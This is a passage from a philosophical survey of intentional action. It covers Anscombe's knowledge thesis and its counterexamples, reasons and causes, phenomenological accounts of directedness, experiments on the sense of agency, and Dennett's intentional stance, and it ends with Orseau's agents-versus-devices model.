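Davidson's counterexample is a man who presses hard on a stack of carbon paper to make ten legible copies at once. He neither knows nor is confident that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. But if he is making ten legible copies, Davidson says, he is certainly making them intentionally. This contradicts what Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, calls the knowledge thesis, which is that nobody can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it.

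A second objection, which Kneer thinks is even more powerful (*Success and Knowledge in action*), is that while someone is still acting, there is no fact yet about whether he will succeed, so he can't know that he is bringing about his goal.

Anscombe's defenders reply to both objections by pointing to the tense of the verb. A woman can be crossing a street and never reach the other side, so she can know that she is crossing it without knowing that she will reach the other side. If the copier can check his sheets and rewrite any that are too faint, he knows that he is making ten copies, even though he doesn't know that his first attempt will produce all ten. If he has only one attempt, as in a copying tournament, the defenders grant that he doesn't know he is making ten copies, but they say that success would then be too lucky to be intentional.

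The second half of this reply is less convincing than the first, because pressing hard is a sensible way to make carbon copies and so is unlike buying a lottery ticket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports experiments that seem to support Davidson's verdict about the case.

In 2019 John Schwenkler described a case that depends less on luck. A man is trying to fill one of many cisterns to poison the people who drink from it. He knows that several are broken, but not which, and the one he is filling happens to be sound. He fills it by his own controlled movements and for a reason, so he is filling it intentionally. Yet he can only say that he thinks he is filling it, since he would believe the same of a broken one.

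Juan Piñeros Glasscock argued in 2020 that the problem is general. Suppose a tired woman swims towards the shore more and more feebly, until she is only drifting. The change is too gradual for her to notice when she stops swimming. Just before she stops, she is still swimming intentionally, but either she is no longer confident that she is, or she would be equally confident a moment later, when she was only drifting. If knowledge requires that one could not easily have been wrong, she does not know that she is swimming. A defender could drop that requirement for practical knowledge, but knowledge that could so easily have been wrong is not worth much. Other philosophers have replied that the argument does not work against a better formulation of the thesis.

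Many philosophers have therefore defended a weaker requirement. Davidson required only that the agent know what he is doing under at least one description under which it is intentional. The copier knows that he is writing, and the man at the cistern knows that he is moving his arms. Kieran Setiya has restricted the requirement to basic actions, which people do without doing anything else as a means. Others restrict it to what the agent is trying to do. These restrictions avoid some of the counterexamples, but they leave out Anscombe's most interesting claim, that people can know what is happening outside their bodies in the way they know their own minds. Another proposal replaces knowledge with belief, but the copier lacks the belief as well.

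The most defensible weaker claim is that people normally know what they are doing when they act intentionally. Schwenkler and several others defend versions of it. It explains why "I didn't know I was doing that" is usually a good reply to an accusation, and it allows for the cases of the copier and the cistern. Anscombe could accept it without giving up her original test, since that test excludes only people who are unaware of what they are doing. The man at the cistern is uncertain whether he is filling it, but he is aware that he may be, and he can say why he wants to.

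It remains unclear how people come by this knowledge. Sarah Paul suggests that they infer it from their intentions, so quickly that they do not notice doing so. Peter Carruthers goes further and holds that people interpret themselves in much the way they interpret others, only with more information. If he is right, the shopper learns what he is doing in much the way the detective does, and he can be wrong about his own reasons.

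### Reasons without causes

That possibility also matters for Davidson's challenge to say, without mentioning causes, which of several reasons someone acted on. George Wilson and Scott Sehon have answered the challenge without relying on what the agent knows. They hold that we explain an action by citing the goal the agent directed it toward, and that we cannot reduce such explanations to explanations by earlier causes.

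In 2016, Guido Löhrer and Sehon gave the example of Mary, who eats some asparagus that is both delicious and healthy, and regards each quality as a reason to eat it. If she would not have eaten it had it been unhealthy, but would have eaten it even had it tasted dull, then she ate it for her health. This answer relies on claims about what she would have done in other circumstances, not on any claim about what caused her to eat.

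Causalists ask what makes those claims true. If a window would not have broken without the stone, that is because the stone broke it, and it seems natural to say that Mary's concern for her health likewise made her eat. Löhrer and Sehon deny that anything causal makes the claims true, and say that the claims rest on the goal-directed structure of her action. Causalists think that appealing to this structure only renames what needs explaining.

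The counterfactuals can also give the wrong answer. Suppose that Mary ate the asparagus for her health, but that if she had learned it was unhealthy, she would have shrugged and eaten it for the taste. The claim that she would not have eaten it if it had been unhealthy is then false, but her health was still her reason. A defender could look at further differences, such as whether she would have finished a badly cooked portion, but someone could construct a similar counterexample for those.

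Alfred Mele replies that matching someone's goals is not enough for action. He imagines Martians who read a man's intentions, prevent those intentions from affecting his body, and then move it exactly as he intended. If he had intended something else, they would have moved it differently. The man's body goes where he wants, but he doesn't seem to be doing anything. Causalists can say that his intentions did not cause the movements in the right way. But they also face a difficulty, since the case of the scientist who works the climber's hands by remote control shows how hard it is to say what the right way is.

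Counterfactuals are good evidence about which reason someone acted on, and Davidson could use them as readily as Sehon. For example, Mary's friends could tell her that asparagus is bad for her and see whether she puts down her fork. But evidence that she acted for a reason need not be what makes it her reason, and the teleological theory has not yet given a convincing account of what does.

### The swapped photographs

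In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people notice when they don't get what they chose. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials they then gave the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons for the choice. Three times per participant, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead.

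Participants spotted only about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and at most about a quarter even counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. In most of the other cases, they explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected woman had, such as earrings. Their explanations were about as detailed and confident as those for their real choices. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

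The experiment doesn't refute Anscombe's claim that people know what they are doing. The participants knew that they were pointing at a photograph, and that they were doing so to show which face they preferred. Their mistakes came later, when they misidentified the face they had chosen and misreported what they had liked about it. Liking someone's earrings isn't a further end that a person pursues by pointing, so it has no place in the order she describes. The experiment is harder to reconcile with what she says about mental causes. She thought people could know without observation what made them jump, and one might expect them to know in the same way what attracted them to a face.

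The participants may have forgotten which face they chose. They had seen the faces only briefly, and the photograph in their hand was good evidence of what they had just picked. If so, they were behaving like a shopper who comes home with margarine, decides that it must have been on his list, and explains why he prefers it. Forgetting explains why they did not notice the swap, but not the reasons they gave, since they could not have remembered being attracted by earrings that the chosen woman was not wearing.

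Since these invented reasons sounded just like the others, a listener can't tell which of the ordinary explanations people remembered and which they made up. This gives some support to Carruthers, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes to meet Davidson's challenge by trusting what agents say about their reasons. An experimenter could better distinguish memory from invention by asking for the reasons before the swap. If people gave the same reasons again afterwards, or protested that they had been given the wrong face, that would suggest that they had known their reasons and that the original participants had merely forgotten theirs. Either way, the watchman's answer deserves more trust while his hand is on the door than when his employer questions him the next morning.

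## How phenomenology understands the directedness of behaviour

While the night watchman pushes the office door, he is thinking about the door or the coat behind it, and probably not about his arm or his reasons. Phenomenologists start by describing such experience as the person lives it, and put off asking what causes it. Edmund Husserl, who founded the movement around 1900, recommended "bracketing" our everyday beliefs. TheCollector's *The Innovative Way Maurice Merleau-Ponty Conceived Behavior* explains that this means neither accepting nor denying them while we ask how things make sense to us. A woman who brackets her belief that there is a cup on the table can still describe how the cup looks to her, including that it looks within reach.

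### An act, its object and the way she means it

Husserl took the idea of intentionality from his teacher Franz Brentano, who revived it in 1874 from Aristotle and the medieval philosophers. Intentionality is the directedness of mental states at an object, as seeing is always of something and hoping always for something. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, Brentano held that every mental phenomenon contains an object in this way and no physical phenomenon does, so physical science cannot replace psychology.

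The word "contains" causes trouble. Suppose the woman reaches for her cup in the dark after someone has cleared it away. If the object of her reaching is inside her mind, she is reaching for something in her mind, which is absurd. But if the object must be a real cup, her reaching has no object, because the cup is gone. Brentano later gave up the view that the object is in the mind.

Husserl distinguished the act of consciousness, its object and the way the person means the object. When a woman sees a cup, remembers it or wants it, these are different acts with the same object. She can also mean the cup in different ways, as the one her sister gave her or as the one nearest the edge of the table. If the cup has gone, the object is missing, but her act is still directed because she still means something as a cup on the table. The same account applies to the man groping in a drawer for matches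 that aren't there, a case that was awkward for the feedback theorists of 1943. It doesn't explain how a brain comes to be directed at an absent cup, and it wasn't meant to.

He also pointed out that she sees the cup from only one side and still sees it as having a back. Her perception includes expectations, which may prove wrong a moment later. Her hand may already be opening for a handle she can't see.

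### The reflex and its stimulus

Watson tried to build behaviour up from reflexes and conditioned reflexes. Merleau-Ponty (1942) objected in *The Structure of Behaviour* that this approach fails even for the reflex. He was more sympathetic to behaviourists than most of their critics were, and he began with behaviour because he thought the concept was neutral between the mental and the physiological.

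A reflex theorist has to say what the stimulus is without mentioning what the organism is doing. Merleau-Ponty argued that this is often impossible, because the organism's own movements help to determine which stimuli reach it. When a man holds a struggling animal, each movement of his hand responds to a tug, but he feels that tug only because of how he has just moved his hand. The pressure that makes the woman tighten her grip on the cup also comes partly from her grip. Her response also depends on the situation. A light touch on the palm may make her fingers close if she is reaching for a cup, but pull back if she is feeling around in a cupboard for a mousetrap.

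The response is as hard to identify as the stimulus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Maurice Merleau-Ponty* quotes his example of a child who has burned himself on a stove. The child learns how to protect himself, rather than to repeat the violent jerk that followed the pain. The two reactions look different but have the same meaning, which is to avoid touching the hot stove. Merleau-Ponty concluded that we can identify stimulus and response only by what the situation means to the organism.

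Skinner's concept of the operant already accounts for the point about the child. A physiologist could answer the point about the stimulus by adding the organism's posture and current activity to the law. So the argument refutes Watson's view of behaviour as a sum of separate reflexes, but it doesn't rule out a more complicated mechanism.

Merleau-Ponty was just as opposed to explaining behaviour by an idea of the goal. In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) he considers an insect that at once uses another leg in place of one it has lost, but makes no substitution if the leg is merely tied. If the insect were aware of an end and looking for means to it, it should make the substitution whenever it couldn't use a leg. A mechanism that responded to the loss of signals from the leg could behave in the same way as the insect, so the example is better evidence against a represented goal than against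 a mechanism.

For Merleau-Ponty, the directedness is in the behaviour, where the agent and a spectator can both find it and either can get it wrong. This is very close to Charles Taylor's claim that anyone in the room can often see what a man is reaching for. But Merleau-Ponty adds that the intentional life at work here is "not yet a representation".

### The man who could grasp but not point

Merleau-Ponty called the body's directedness towards things "motor intentionality". When a woman reaches for a cup, her hand turns and opens to fit the handle as it approaches, without her first working out where the handle is. Similarly, a typist can hit the right keys even if she couldn't draw the keyboard.

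Merleau-Ponty's main evidence was Johann Schneider, a German soldier with a brain injury from the First World War, whom Adhémar Gelb and Kurt Goldstein examined. In a passage Sean Kelly quotes in *Merleau-Ponty on the Body*, Schneider can't point to a part of his body when told to, but quickly moves his hand to the place where a mosquito is stinging him. Heinbokel (2021), in *From Johann to Maurice*, takes Merleau-Ponty's heavy use of such reports as a sign that phenomenology and science are not simply opposed.

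If Schneider just had a belief about where the sting was, he should have been able to use that belief to point to the spot as well as to scratch it. Kelly draws on this case to argue that motor intentionality differs from other mental states, whose content we can usually separate from the attitude a person takes to it. For example, one person can believe that the cup is full while another hopes that it is, and the content is the same. Kelly argues that we can't make this separation for motor intentionality, because Schneider's understanding of where he was stung is part of reaching for the spot, and he can't separate that understanding from the reaching and use it for something else.

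Both Merleau-Ponty's use of the case and Schneider's diagnosis have been questioned. Jensen (2009), in *Motor intentionality and the case of Schneider*, finds that Merleau-Ponty uses the case in two incompatible ways. Sometimes he takes Schneider's grasping to show intact motor intentionality, and sometimes he takes Schneider's failures to show what happens to people who have lost it. Jensen recommends keeping only the second argument. Schneider was originally considered the first well-defined case of apperceptive visual agnosia, in which people have trouble perceiving shapes although their basic vision works. Marotta and Behrmann (2004), in *Patient Schn*, report doubts about whether the original investigations were valid and suggest reclassifying the case.

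A later patient provides better evidence for the split between grasping and judging. In 1991 Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues described D.F., who could not turn a card to match the angle of a slot in front of her, but turned it correctly when she posted it through the slot. She also opened her fingers to the right width when picking up objects whose width she could not show with her finger and thumb. This supports Merleau-Ponty's claim that a hand can be directed at something without a judgement to guide it. But D.F.'s brain must have carried information about the angle and the width, so her case is no evidence that she acted without any representation of them.

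### What the agent looks forward to and what the observer looks back on

Alfred Schutz, an Austrian sociologist, applied Husserl's methods to the way people understand one another. In *The Phenomenology of the Social World* (1932) he defined action as behaviour that a person has projected, meaning that she has pictured the act as already done. EBSCO's *The Phenomenology of the Social World by Alfred Schutz* explains that he distinguished "in-order-to" motives, which concern the future, from "because" motives, which concern the past. A woman reaches for a cup in order to drink, but she may also do so because she grew up in a house where everyone had tea at four.

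In ordinary speech, "because" can introduce either kind of motive. A man who says he opened his umbrella "because it's raining" could equally say that he opened it in order to stay dry, so he is giving an in-order-to motive. The explanation that cites the woman's childhood can't be rephrased this way, since she isn't drinking tea in order to have had that childhood.

While a person is acting, she is aware only of her in-order-to motive. To find her because-motives, she has to look back on what she did, which puts her in much the same position as anyone else. An observer who knows her history might even do better. Skinner's histories of reinforcement are, in effect, because-motives, and Schutz's distinction helps to explain why we can learn from them and still not know what someone is trying to do.

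The observer has more trouble with the in-order-to motive, because he doesn't know where the action starts and stops. Suppose the woman picks up the cup, carries it to the sink and rinses it. She may have been clearing up from the start, or she may have picked it up to drink and then noticed a fly in it. Her project determines whether this was one action or two. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* quotes Schutz's complaint that sociologists who ignore the project divide up actions arbitrarily. It uses the complaint to argue, as critics of behaviourism have, that nobody can pick out actions without mentioning people's ends. But Bennett's goals are ends too, and an observer might discover that she was clearing up by noticing that she took the other cups as well.

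Schutz's definition does not easily fit things people do without forethought. If the cup slides off the table and the woman catches it, she has no time to picture the catch as already done, but catching it is certainly something she does.

### Searle and Dreyfus

In *Intentionality* (1983), John Searle distinguishes prior intentions, which a person forms before acting, from intentions in action, which a person has while acting. The woman had no prior intention to catch the cup, but Searle could say she had an intention in action, since he holds that every action has one, even without a prior intention.

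Intentions in action have conditions of satisfaction, which state what must happen for the intention to succeed. When the woman reaches for the cup, her intention in action is satisfied if and only if

1. her hand takes hold of the cup, and
2. this very intention causes her hand to do so.

If someone grabs her wrist and closes her fingers round the cup, the first condition is met but not the second. Like Anscombe's shopping list, the intention sets a standard for what happens.

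Searle thinks an intention leaves some details of an action unspecified and depends on what he calls the Background, a set of abilities that do not themselves represent anything, such as knowing how to grip and swallow. Without these abilities, a person would need an instruction for gripping, then another for applying that instruction, and so on without end.

Hubert Dreyfus thought that Searle had not gone far enough. His *Intelligence without representation* (2002) argues that we can describe and explain both learning and skilful action without representations in the mind or the brain. It takes two ideas from Merleau-Ponty. The "intentional arc" is the tight connection between body and world. As someone becomes skilful, she sees finer differences between situations, and these draw finer responses from her. The "tendency to achieve a maximal grip" is the body's tendency to keep moving towards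 a better hold on its situation. The woman feels the cup slipping and adjusts her fingers until it no longer feels wrong, and she needn't have pictured the final grip to do so. According to a review of *Skillful Coping* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dreyfus thinks representations play a role only when someone starts to learn a skill, as when a learner driver tells himself to change gear at a certain speed.

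Dreyfus compared this to a soap bubble, which settles into a sphere because each bit of film responds to the forces around it, although nothing in the bubble represents a sphere.

In *The Phenomenological Illusion*, Searle (2005) answers that phenomenologists mistake how things seem in experience for how they are. He never claimed that people notice their conditions of satisfaction. A tennis player absorbed in a rally may not be thinking of a goal, but he is trying to return the ball, and if it goes into the net he has failed.

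Each side also accused the other of misreading. *Dreyfus Searle Debate* (2019) recounts that relations soured when Dreyfus began to link Searle's philosophy to Husserl's, which Searle disliked. Husserl's defenders disliked the comparison too. Mabaquiao (2009), in *A Review of Dreyfus on Heidegger's Critique of Husserl's Intentionality*, denies that Searle's theory of action can substitute for Husserl's. Lotz (2016), in *Cognitivism and Practical Intentionality*, calls Dreyfus's attack on Husserl "shadow-boxing", because he thinks Husserl never held that consciousness works through representations in Dreyfus's sense.

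Much of the dispute is about what "representation" means. When Searle says that an intention represents its conditions of satisfaction, he means little more than that it has them. Dreyfus uses the word for something in the mind or brain that guides a movement by specifying its goal. Someone could accept that the woman's reaching can succeed or fail and still agree with Dreyfus that no such representation guides it.

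They do disagree about whether each small adjustment has a condition of success. Dreyfus thinks that a skilled person often senses only that things are getting better or worse. That is plausible for the movements of her fingers, but much less so for the whole action. She wants that cup of tea, not just a comfortable grip, so if her fingers close snugly on her neighbour's cup, she has made a mistake. The soap bubble comparison doesn't help here, because a bubble can't make mistakes and nobody thinks it is doing anything. Introspection can't settle the claim that the brain contains no representations, and D.F.'s finger movements count against it.

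Phenomenologists offer a position that the argument between behaviourists and their critics tended to hide. They reject behaviourism because they think we misdescribe someone reaching for a cup if we leave out that her movement is directed at it. But Merleau-Ponty and Dreyfus deny that she must also represent what she is going to do. If they are right, an observer can leave out her intention, in the sense of a plan, but not the intentionality of her movement, meaning its directedness at the cup. This account works best for actions like catching a falling cup, and wouldn't explain why someone had booked a dentist's appointment for June.

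### The feeling of doing it oneself

Searle based his argument for intentions in action partly on how acting feels. When the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated a patient's motor cortex, the patient's hand moved, but the patient insisted that Penfield had done it. Searle said the patient lacked the experience of acting. Psychologists now study a similar experience as the "sense of agency", which *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* defines as the experience of initiating our actions and controlling their outcomes.

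That experience can be wrong. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley proposed that people infer that they willed an action when a thought about it comes just before it, matches it and has no obvious rival as its cause. To test how much timing matters, they had 51 students each share a computer mouse with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. Together they moved a cursor around a picture of about fifty small objects, such as a swan and a car, stopping about every half-minute. After each stop, the student marked a point on a line running from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", which the experimenters converted to a percentage.

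Students also heard words through headphones. On four trials the partner forced a stop at a particular object, and the student heard its name 30, 5 or 1 seconds before the stop, or 1 second after it. Students rated these forced stops as 52 per cent intended on average, compared with 56 per cent for stops they were free to make. Ratings were higher when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after. On free stops, hearing a word didn't draw the cursor to the object, so the students had probably not been steering towards it on the forced ones.

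The evidence is thin because the partner often failed to force the stop in time, which left only 27 to 40 usable responses for each timing, and only eight students had usable responses for all four. It is also odd that people rated stops they were free to make as only 56 per cent intended. In *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, Reimer (2020) offers the simple explanation that two people were pushing the mouse. The students may have been unsure how much their own hands had contributed, and may have taken the question about intention to be about that. If so, they misjudged the effect of a hand movement rather than a thought.

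Wegner and Wheatley concluded that we are wrong to believe our conscious thoughts cause our actions. Their experiment doesn't show this, even if we ignore Reimer's objection. People who sometimes think they caused another person's movement can still be right about most of their own. Searle had already conceded, in a passage that Wegner and Wheatley quote, that having the experience of acting doesn't guarantee that the experience causes the body to move.

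Asking people whether they intended something invites them to guess, so researchers have looked for a less direct measure. In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) had nine people use a clock like Libet's to report when events happened. In one condition, they pressed a key whenever they liked. In another, a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex made the hand twitch, much as Penfield's electrode had. In a third, a pulse to a different part of the brain made a click but no movement. A tone followed each event after 250 milliseconds. The researchers compared each reported time with the time people gave when the same event happened alone.

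| Before the tone | Shift in that event | Shift in the tone | Change in perceived interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 61 ms shorter |
| Twitch from a magnetic pulse | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 58 ms longer |
| Click without movement | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 1 ms shorter |

People experienced voluntary presses and their tones as closer together in time, and twitches and their tones as further apart. Haggard and colleagues called the first effect intentional binding. In a second experiment, with twelve students, the tone seemed 97 milliseconds early when it followed the press by 250 milliseconds, but only 11 milliseconds early when it followed by 650. The effect was weaker when people couldn't predict the delay.

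In 2012 Marc Buehner found that binding occurs even when a machine presses the button, so binding alone does not let experimenters detect intention without asking about it. A press also differs from a twitch in more than intention, since someone who presses a key naturally takes the press to have caused the tone, whereas someone whose hand jerks may not. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* cites an experiment in which binding disappeared once people believed that the first event had not caused the second.

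The results for the twitches may have an explanation that doesn't involve intention, although they seem to be the best evidence for it. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* (2019) proposes that when people take one event to have caused another, they shift the perceived interval towards the length they expect, so that *t*ₒ − *t*ₐ ≈ μ, where *t*ₐ and *t*ₒ are the perceived times of the action and the outcome, and μ is the expected interval. On average, people noticed their key presses 6 milliseconds late and the twitches 83 milliseconds late. The interval before the tone would therefore have seemed to last about 259 milliseconds after a press and about 182 after a twitch. If people expected something in between, the first interval would shrink and the second would stretch, whether or not the movement was intended.

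This explains the direction of the shifts but not their size. The perceived intervals ended up at 198 milliseconds for presses and 240 for twitches, which reversed their order, and a pull towards one shared value can't do that by itself. With only nine participants, though, the reversal may be due to chance.

Some researchers still defend the original interpretation. *A Psychophysical Window onto the Subjective Experience of Compulsion* (2021) maintains that binding requires both causality and intention. But *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* (2022) reports that recent studies have found comparable binding without intended actions, and that any effect of intention was rather small. On present evidence, binding probably shows that someone took one event to have caused another. A woman who knocks her cup off the table with her elbow takes the knock to have caused the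 crash, but she didn't intend either.

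## Ascribing intentions as a way of predicting behaviour

Someone who sees the woman reach for her cup can predict that she will drink from it without knowing about her nerves or how reaching feels to her. Daniel Dennett made such predictions the test of whether something has beliefs, desires and intentions. He asks what an observer gains by ascribing an intention rather than what an intention is made of.

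### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to work out its next move.

To use the physical stance, the player would start with the state of every component and apply the laws of nature to trace the signals from the move he typed in to the move the machine printed. This is possible in principle, but nobody could do it in practice. People mostly take the physical stance towards breakdowns, as when they predict that the computer won't reply because it isn't plugged in.

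Someone predicting a chess computer's moves from the design stance would follow the program's instructions and assume that every part works as designed, whatever it is made of. We do the same when we predict that a match will light if we strike it. The prediction fails if a part breaks. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated for even their designers to predict this way.

A person playing chess against a computer can take the intentional stance by asking what the best move is for a player with the computer's goals and information, and predicting that the computer will make it. That information might include the person's weakness for exchanging knights for bishops. The prediction fails if a part breaks or the program plays badly. It is also inexact. Dennett later remarked that the intentional stance can usually rule out only about 90 per cent of the legal moves in chess. Still,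 that might leave the person with three or four replies to prepare for instead of thirty or forty.

Dennett uses the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour we can, at least sometimes, explain and predict in this way. He thinks it is a mistake to worry about whether the computer really has beliefs, because the player makes the same calculation whether he speaks of its beliefs or its stored information. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he went further and held that to have beliefs is just to be a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts.

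Dennett (1981), in *Brainstorms*, says that something believes snow is white if and only if we can predictively attribute that belief to it. He defends this apparently circular definition by comparison with computer programs. Two computers made of different parts can be at the same point in the same program. They share a system of description that places both at that point and lets us predict what both will do next. We can use such descriptions without first translating them into physics. Dennett hopes to justify talk of beliefs and intentions in the same way, though he admits that his rules for ascribing them are much looser than the mathematics of computation.

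His standard supports ascribing intentions as well as desires, since desires alone do not always predict what someone will do, as Bratman's holidaymaker showed.

### The predictions hidden in Skinner's box

Dennett accepts part of Skinner's case against mental terms. Suppose Tom wants to visit Macy's, thinks the shop is uptown and catches the uptown bus. If we explain his choice of bus by that want and that belief, we assume he is intelligent enough to infer which bus to take, so our explanation can't also explain what makes him intelligent. Dennett calls this taking out a loan of intelligence, which a psychologist must eventually repay by describing a mechanism. He thinks Skinner was wrong to forbid the loan altogether. Geneticists, for example, worked productively for years with the word "gene" before anyone knew what a gene was.

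Finding the mechanism behind a behaviour sometimes shows that the intentional explanation was false, but not always. A *Sphex* wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes in to inspect it, comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times. We conclude that we had credited her with too much thought. Dennett argues that the simplicity of the mechanism, rather than its existence, leads us to this conclusion. If an engineer explained a chess computer in hundreds of pages of complicated detail, we would not conclude that it had never worked out its moves.

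He also argues that Skinner's successful predictions are really intentional predictions. Suppose a mouse has learned to take four steps and press a bar with its nose, and we then move the bar an inch further away. If a law connected the stimulus to those bodily movements, the mouse would jab its nose into empty air, but everyone expects it to take a fifth step.

Skinner's operants already allow for the fifth step, since they group responses by their effect. Dennett answers this with another example. We train a man to press the button under the longer of two pictures, and then show him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. If his training had tied his behaviour to the real lengths, the illusion would not affect him, but we expect him to choose the line that looks longer. This is a good argument against the view that only the real effect matters.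 Skinner could reply that the sight of the lines controls the pressing and that the arrowheads change the sight. He would then have to describe that sight without mentioning how long the lines look to the man. That may be possible for lines, but it would be much harder for remarks about a painting.

### Patterns and fictions

If intentions are only aids to prediction, they may seem to be convenient fictions. Dennett (1991) replies in *Real Patterns* that a strategy can predict behaviour only by relying on some order in it, and that this order is real.

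Dennett's simplest example is a set of pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to make five black squares, but it also changed some of the dots at random. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, sending the rule and a list of the exceptions takes far fewer. The worst picture has so many exceptions that this description is no shorter. He says a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can think of it.

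He then considers the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one rule about how many of their neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. An observer who knew only the rule could predict every flicker, but only by following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. If he realised that the flickering was a game of chess, he could predict White's next move by working out the best one, and he would be right most of the time. Dennett thinks we save as much work when we predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at him.

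The philosopher Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs are real only if a matching pattern of structures exists in the brain. Dennett disagrees, and quotes Anscombe's remark that practical reasoning describes an order in intentional actions, not a mental process. He thinks that many small processes could produce this order without any of them representing it, just as birds' wings fit the principles of aerodynamics although nothing in the bird represents those principles.

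Two observers can find different patterns in the same data. One may use a simple pattern and accept many errors, while the other uses a complicated pattern and makes fewer. If both could make money by betting on their predictions, Dennett sees no need to say that only one of them is right. This is easier to accept for patterns of dots than for motives. Davidson's poisoner wants both to spare Charles pain and to have him out of the way. If the two motives predicted everything the poisoner did equally well, Dennett would have to say that there was no fact about which one he acted on.

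### Thermostats

By Dennett's test, too many things seem to count as agents. We can predict a thermostat's behaviour by saying that it wants the room to be at 68 degrees and thinks the room is too cold. We could even say that a lectern wants to stay where it is. In *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett excludes the lectern because we learn nothing new by ascribing a desire to it. He accepts the thermostat as a very simple case. The intentional stance would become more useful if engineers gave the thermostat more senses and more ways to warm the house. Dennett sees no point in this process at which real beliefs would suddenly begin.

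Bennett is stricter in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. His rule is that we should not explain behaviour by a goal if a simpler law covers the same cases. The thermostat's switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and this covers everything the goal of 68 degrees was supposed to explain, so Bennett thinks the intentional account is false. He would say the same of a chameleon if a single mechanism linked a fly's position to the flick of the chameleon's tongue.

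Davidson took Bennett's rule to mean that an animal could lose its beliefs when we discovered how it worked. Bennett replied that his rule depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anyone knows about it. He also treats it as a matter of degree.

Dennett could accept most of this, because his own account of patterns gives a similar result. "Closes at 66 and opens at 70" is about as short as a description of the thermostat's supposed beliefs and desires, so ascribing them doesn't make its behaviour any simpler to describe. The thermostat is therefore at best a borderline case for the intentional stance, and it doesn't show that the stance is useless for predicting what mice do.

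### The machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a machine that could discuss chess or grief as sensibly as a person, although nothing intelligent happens inside it. He says it has the intelligence of a toaster. Only a finite number of typed conversations can fit into an hour, and Block imagines programmers listing every one in which the machine's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with it and prints the next line. When the person answers, the machine finds one that starts with those three lines, and so on.

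If Block is right, being predictable from the intentional stance is not enough for having beliefs or intentions. Dennett answers that nobody could build the machine, because the list would need more entries than there are particles in the universe. Anything that can keep up such a conversation must therefore work in some other way. This is a good defence of using behaviour as evidence of belief, but not of defining belief by behaviour, since Block needs only to show that the machine is conceivable.

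Bennett's rule does not clearly exclude the machine either. The machine uses the same search every time, but the sentences that trigger the search share no sensory feature on which a simpler law could be based.

A causal theorist can say more exactly that Block's machine lacks a single state that affects many of its replies, as a belief affects many of a person's actions. If a woman learns that her dentist has moved, her new belief will affect what she says, which bus she takes and what she writes in her diary. In Block's machine, each reply has its own entry, and the programmers could alter one without changing any of the others.

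### Motives in a film of moving shapes

Observers may also see intentions where there are none. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a door in it. The shapes were pieces of cardboard that Heider and Simmel moved a little between exposures. They showed the film twice to each of three groups of women undergraduates.

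They asked the 34 women in one group simply to write down what happened in the film. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she once called the large triangle "he". The others described the shapes as living beings, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story.

Heider and Simmel told another group, of 36 people, to treat the movements as human actions, and asked them ten questions. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar. When asked why the disc went into the house, 33 said it was hiding or seeking safety. Eighteen thought the triangles were men fighting over a woman. These answers show how far people agree about motives. The first group is better evidence that people see motives unprompted, since this group had been told to treat the movements as human actions.

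The remaining 44 women saw the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, though their stories varied much more. Where the large triangle had seemed to hit the small one, the small one now seemed to hit the large one, because viewers took whichever shape moved first to be the cause. When one shape moved behind another, they relied on the rest of the story to decide whether it was chasing the other or being led.

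According to *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, many later researchers used the same film, and much of this evidence may therefore depend on its peculiarities. Viewers' responses to the film still show that a vivid impression of intention is poor evidence of a real one, because they had that impression of cardboard shapes, which have no intentions.

Dennett's test for ascribing intentions is whether doing so helps us predict behaviour, not whether something seems to have them. The film is still awkward for him, because a viewer who thinks the large triangle is chasing the disc can predict that the disc will dart into another corner. Dennett could say that this pattern is real but comes from Heider and Simmel, who arranged the movements, much as the meaning of words on a page comes from the writer. We could have checked this by putting an obstacle in the disc's path during filming,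 since only the experimenters could have steered the disc round it.

### Comparing a goal with a device

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that connects its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. They calculate how probable the observed behaviour is under each description, then use Bayes' rule to work out how likely the system is to be an agent. They illustrate the method with the paths of an object in a simple grid world.

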